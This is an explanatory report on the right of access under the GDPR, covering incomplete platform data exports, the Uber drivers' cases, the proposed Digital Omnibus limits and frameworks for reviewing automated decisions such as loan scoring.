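Repeated requests revealed further gaps. A later Instagram export lacked 6% of the likes listed in an earlier one. In one comparison of YouTube exports, the later export lacked 12% of the earlier viewing entries. Most of the missing entries were advertisements, and the rest were videos no longer on the platform.

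The researchers also collected data exports from 80 real users in eight countries and found that the periods covered varied widely. YouTube provided a person's entire viewing history, while Instagram provided roughly one or two weeks. TikTok gave some people about 180 days and others about 455, even within Germany and within France. This comparison included only people who had used TikTok for at least 450 days, so newer accounts do not explain the difference.

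The audit does not prove that the companies were hiding data, because it used one bot account per platform and could only observe what the accounts did and what the exports contained. Instagram may not have kept a record of the Reels, and a company does not have to supply data it no longer holds. But the exports included no explanation of the gaps, so recipients could not tell whether a company had deleted the missing data or left it out.

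The three exports also omitted why a person had seen a particular advertisement. People in the 2022 study could find the answer to this question, one of the study's three, because the imagined company had disclosed it. A designer working only from these real exports could not have built that page.

Instagram's result casts the most doubt on judging disclosures by asking the people who read them. More people chose its export as the most transparent than chose either rival's, yet it was the one that left out a whole feed. The participants saw only extracts, so they could hardly have known this. The bot accounts could support a better user test. Because researchers know exactly what each account did, they could show people the same data in several designs, mark their answers to questions about it, and delete some records to see whether anyone notices.

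## Using disclosures to hold organisations and AI systems to account

A readable disclosure leads to consequences only if someone notices a problem, can prove it, and can take it to a body that will hear the complaint and has the power to act. Under the GDPR, people can complain to a national regulator or go to court, and a non-profit group can represent them. Regulators can fine a company or order it to change its practices, and courts can award compensation.

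Suppose, for illustration, that half of people get past each of these four hurdles. Only one problem in 16 would then lead to a consequence. If better disclosures meant that everyone noticed the problem, the figure would double to one in eight, but the other three hurdles would still stop most complaints. Good design may also help people prove their case, for instance by showing where a piece of data came from, but it cannot make a regulator open an investigation.

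### What could push organisations to improve

Norval and colleagues identify three drivers of better practice. The first is regulators, who can issue warnings and reprimands when disclosures fall short of the law. In 2022 the researchers thought regulators' guidance paid too little attention to disclosures, but they saw promise in recent action against manipulative design, such as the French regulator's fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook over cookies. The EDPB's guidelines have since filled part of the gap in guidance.

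Industry bodies could also write codes of conduct or set up certification schemes in which regulators or accredited bodies issue the certificates. A company that followed an approved code would have some reassurance that its approach was defensible. This is probably the weakest of the three drivers, because companies help to write the codes they would have to follow. Campaign groups, researchers and well-informed individuals can apply outside pressure by publicly criticising poor disclosures and demanding the information they need.

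The main obstacle is that many companies make money from personal data and may gain from staying opaque. Norval and colleagues reply that openness also benefits companies, since outsiders may spot faults they have missed and users may trust them more. This argument is reasonable for a company that has made an honest mistake, but it will hardly persuade one whose profits depend on a practice its users would reject. Cost is not a convincing excuse for the largest companies, which already employ people to design their apps.

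### The Uber drivers' requests

People can make access requests together. Six Uber drivers, for example, sought their personal data and information about how Uber matched drivers with passengers, set prices and used ratings. They wanted to understand how automated systems made or influenced decisions about their work.

*Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) reports that in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal upheld drivers' claims against Uber and required it to disclose specified personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, lost a similar case.

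Four Uber drivers also challenged the company's decision to deactivate their accounts after its systems had flagged suspected fraud. The GDPR restricts important decisions that a company makes solely by automated means, so it mattered whether a person had properly reviewed each deactivation. The court found that Uber had not shown such a review for three of the four drivers. Uber had not heard their side or shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to change the outcome.

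These cases support the idea that disclosures can help people hold a company to account, but they offer little evidence that better design alone would help. The drivers' main problem was that Uber had not given them the information, which a clearer layout would not have fixed. They also needed lawyers and patience. The German news site netzpolitik.org was already covering their demands in 2020, about three years before the ruling.

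### Access requests as a research method

One driver's records can show what Uber paid for a trip, but not whether it paid other drivers more for the same work. If a hundred drivers pool their data, they can compare trips of similar length at the same time of day and look for differences in pay that distance and demand do not explain. A union could use the results in negotiations or as evidence in court.

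Academics use a similar method called data donation. Volunteers request their own data from a platform and give researchers a copy. In a careful study, software on the volunteer's device extracts only the relevant records, and the volunteer checks them before sending anything. Researchers can then study what real people did over months or years, and they need nothing from the platform beyond the response it is legally required to give. However, the volunteers may not be typical users, and their data often contains information about other people.

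Karnam and colleagues used test accounts alongside donated exports. Test accounts are better for checking whether an export is complete, while donated exports are better for studying how people behave. Because of the gap they found in Instagram's export, a researcher with only donated exports might have concluded that the volunteers never watched Reels.

Both methods work best with raw, machine-readable files. A researcher who receives a thousand exports wants to process them with one program, which is harder when the data arrives as web pages designed for reading. This is another reason to supply the raw data alongside a disclosure interface.

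### The proposal to restrict access requests

The European Commission unveiled its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law, in November 2025 (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). It would let a controller reject an access request, or charge for it, if the person "abuses" their GDPR rights for purposes other than protecting their data. A legal commentary on Mondaq notes that the controller would still have to demonstrate that the request is "manifestly unfounded or excessive". But an explanatory passage in the proposal would lower the standard of proof to a "reasonable level".

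The proposal would make a person's motive matter more than it does now. In case C-307/22, decided in 2023, the CJEU held that a patient could have a free first copy of their dental records even if they wanted it for a negligence claim.

The Commission's reason is that some people misuse the right. Its examples include people who try to provoke a refusal so they can demand compensation, and people who offer to withdraw a request in return for a benefit. It presents the whole package as a simplification that could save up to €5 billion in administrative costs by 2029.

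noyb replies that the bigger problem is companies failing to answer valid requests, and offers its own compliance figures as evidence. Those figures come from disputed cases and do not measure abuse, so they cannot show that the Commission's concern is groundless. The EDPB's survey is more useful here. Most of the organisations that responded had received very few requests, which makes it hard to believe that abusive requests are a heavy burden on most of them. A few organisations may still receive a great many.

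In a study for the European Trade Union Institute, Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec examined the likely effects of the proposed rules on workers. As Turki describes, they took four workplace cases that had led to regulatory action or successful legal claims, including the Uber and Ola cases, and asked what would have happened under those rules. They concluded that an employer could resist a request by arguing that the worker was gathering evidence for an employment dispute. Workers might then have to make more specific requests, challenge refusals or pay for legal help to see information their employer already holds.

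This is a prediction from an institute that represents workers' interests, and a court might not accept the employer's argument. The Uber drivers could have answered that they wanted to know how the company used their data, which is surely a data protection purpose. But they also wanted to improve their position at work, and the two aims are hard to separate. Even a weak objection could delay a case by months. Researchers who ask volunteers to request their data would face the same uncertainty, because their purpose is research.

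The Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. It backed changes to simplify how organisations respond to "unfounded or excessive" requests, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). That suggests governments share the Commission's general aim, but it is unclear whether they accept a test based on the person's purpose. Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that the European Parliament is expected to settle its position in February 2027 and that negotiations will follow. The existing right of access applies until a new law takes effect.

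The Commission also proposed to relax the rules on automated decisions. At present, a company that says it needs to automate a decision may have to explain why a human could not have made it just as well. Under the proposal, the fact that a human could have made the decision would no longer be enough to defeat the company's argument. The trade union study found that this would have strengthened Uber's position in the deactivation case. The governments may not accept this change. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by a network of European digital rights groups, found that an early Council text appeared to drop the changes to this part of the GDPR.

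### Reviewing an automated decision

The deactivation case depended on what Uber's reviewers had known and done, which an export of the drivers' trips could not have shown. Cobbe and colleagues' proposal, reviewability, is meant to address such problems by keeping records of the whole decision process.

Cobbe and colleagues took the idea from English administrative law, which governs decisions by public bodies. A judge reviewing such a decision asks whether the official considered the relevant facts, ignored irrelevant ones, avoided the appearance of bias and made the decision personally. The judge does not usually ask whether the decision was right. A court can often answer these questions about an automated system without understanding the mathematics of the model. Cobbe and colleagues argue only that the same broad approach would be useful, not that private companies should meet the legal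 standards for public bodies.

The framework has four stages. Commissioning covers the decision whether to have a system, including its purpose, the assessment of its risks and any purchase from a supplier. Development covers the data and the building and testing of the model. Operation covers decisions made using the system and their effects, and investigation covers audits and disclosures.

Suppose a bank refuses someone a loan because a model bought from a supplier gave them a low score. The table applies the four stages to this case.

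| Stage | What the applicant needs | What an auditor needs | What a court needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioning | To know that the bank uses automated scoring | The system's purpose, the risk assessment and the supplier's contract | Who approved the system, and on what legal basis |
| Development | The kinds of data that affect the score | Details of the training data, and test results for different groups | Evidence of whether the bank knew about a flaw |
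| Operation | The data used about them and the main reasons for the refusal | Inputs, scores and outcomes for many applicants | A reliable record of how the bank handled this application |
| Investigation | A way to challenge the refusal, and the result of the challenge | Earlier audits and any repairs that followed | What the bank did after it learned of a problem, and when |

Different records would reveal different faults. If an employee typed the applicant's monthly income of €2,500 into the field for annual income, an explanation that the bank refused the loan because of "low income" would describe the model's behaviour correctly but would not reveal the mistake. The applicant would spot it at once if the disclosure included the income figure the employee had entered.

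If the model gives lower scores to people from certain neighbourhoods, a single applicant is unlikely to notice. An auditor could find the pattern by comparing thousands of applications, but would also need to know how the bank defined fairness. Cobbe and colleagues discuss a US model that predicted whether defendants would reoffend. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were more than twice as likely as white defendants to have been rated medium or high risk. The developers replied that black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. In practice a model cannot satisfy both definitions of fairness at once, so an organisation should record which one it chose and why.

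The court might be more interested in whether anyone had reviewed the refusal. The bank's manual could require a manager to check every case, while the system's log shows that the manager approved 200 refusals in an hour, one every 18 seconds. Cobbe and colleagues insist on recording what actually happens because daily practice often differs from the written procedure.

Disclosure is also harder when an organisation buys its system from a supplier. Cobbe and colleagues describe an Australian case in which an applicant could not find out how an automated system had calculated rental subsidies, because the system belonged to another company and intellectual property law protected it. They recommend that organisations secure a right to audit their suppliers or obtain information from them, which is much easier to do before signing the contract.

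Keeping more records is not always better, because detailed logs of decisions about people create privacy risks and may interest the police or intelligence agencies. The researchers therefore want organisations to decide in advance who may need an account of each stage, and to keep the records those people would need. They also accept that good records will not reveal everything about a company's business model or correct an imbalance of power.

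Disclosure is the last step in this framework, so the approach in "Disclosure by Design" can only present what the organisation recorded earlier. If the bank never logged the income figure it used, even a well-designed page cannot show it to the applicant.

### What the law requires for automated decisions

In February 2025, the CJEU clarified in case C-203/22 what a person can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had rated them a poor risk. The customer asked for the "meaningful information about the logic involved" that Article 15 of the GDPR requires.

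The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach the result. Handing over a complex formula is not enough, because most people could not understand it. The Court suggested that a company might instead explain how far different personal data would have changed the outcome. In the loan example, the bank could tell the applicant that an annual income of €28,000 would have led to approval. Since the applicant earns €30,000, they would know something had gone wrong.

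The applicant can learn from such an explanation how to get a different answer, but not whether the bank should be using that information or whether it treats other groups worse.

The Court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must give it to the regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's rights. This is sensible because an independent body can check the claim of secrecy without making the information public.

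The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk, including most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 12 requires these systems to log events automatically. Article 13 requires the supplier to make the system clear enough for the organisation using it to interpret the results. The supplier must also provide instructions that cover matters such as accuracy and known risks. These two articles would give a bank much of the information it needs to answer an applicant or an auditor, but they do not entitle the applicant to see the logs or the instructions.

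Article 86 gives people affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for a clear explanation of the AI system's role in it and of the decision's main elements. This could help people whom the GDPR does not, because it also covers cases where a human makes the final decision using the system's output.

The duties in Articles 12 and 13 do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them in a separate part of the Digital Omnibus, in force since July (Cornelißen, 2026, *Daten-Omnibus*). For credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter of the Act, and the Commission did not propose to postpone it, so it has probably applied formally since August. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and the EU also postponed the rules that define them, so it is doubtful whether an applicant could rely on it in December 2026.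 For now, the GDPR is the safer basis for a request.

Norval and colleagues warned that the details of machine-learning models may not suit an interface. This is less of a problem for individuals, because the CJEU's ruling entitles them to an explanation they can understand, and they rarely need the model's inner workings. Auditors do need technical details, but they usually have the training to read them. For them, the researchers suggest combining a disclosure with existing documentation, such as datasheets, which describe how a dataset was collected and prepared, and model cards, which set out a model's intended uses and test results.

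### Later work and uptake

Singh's group has continued to work on these problems. In *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (2023), Cobbe, Michael Veale and Singh examine systems that several companies build and run together. Each company may see only its own part, which makes it harder to decide who should make the disclosure. If a bank combines one company's data with another's model on a third company's servers, the applicant will probably ask the bank, which may not know the answer. In *Navigating the Audit Landscape* (2023), Norval, Richard Cloete and Singh propose a framework to help developers build virtual and augmented reality systems that others can audit.

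Other researchers have built tools similar to those in "Disclosure by Design", such as the browser extension by Karnam and colleagues and the dashboard by Quériaux and colleagues. The similarity does not prove that the paper influenced either project, and it is unclear whether any company or regulator has adopted its method.
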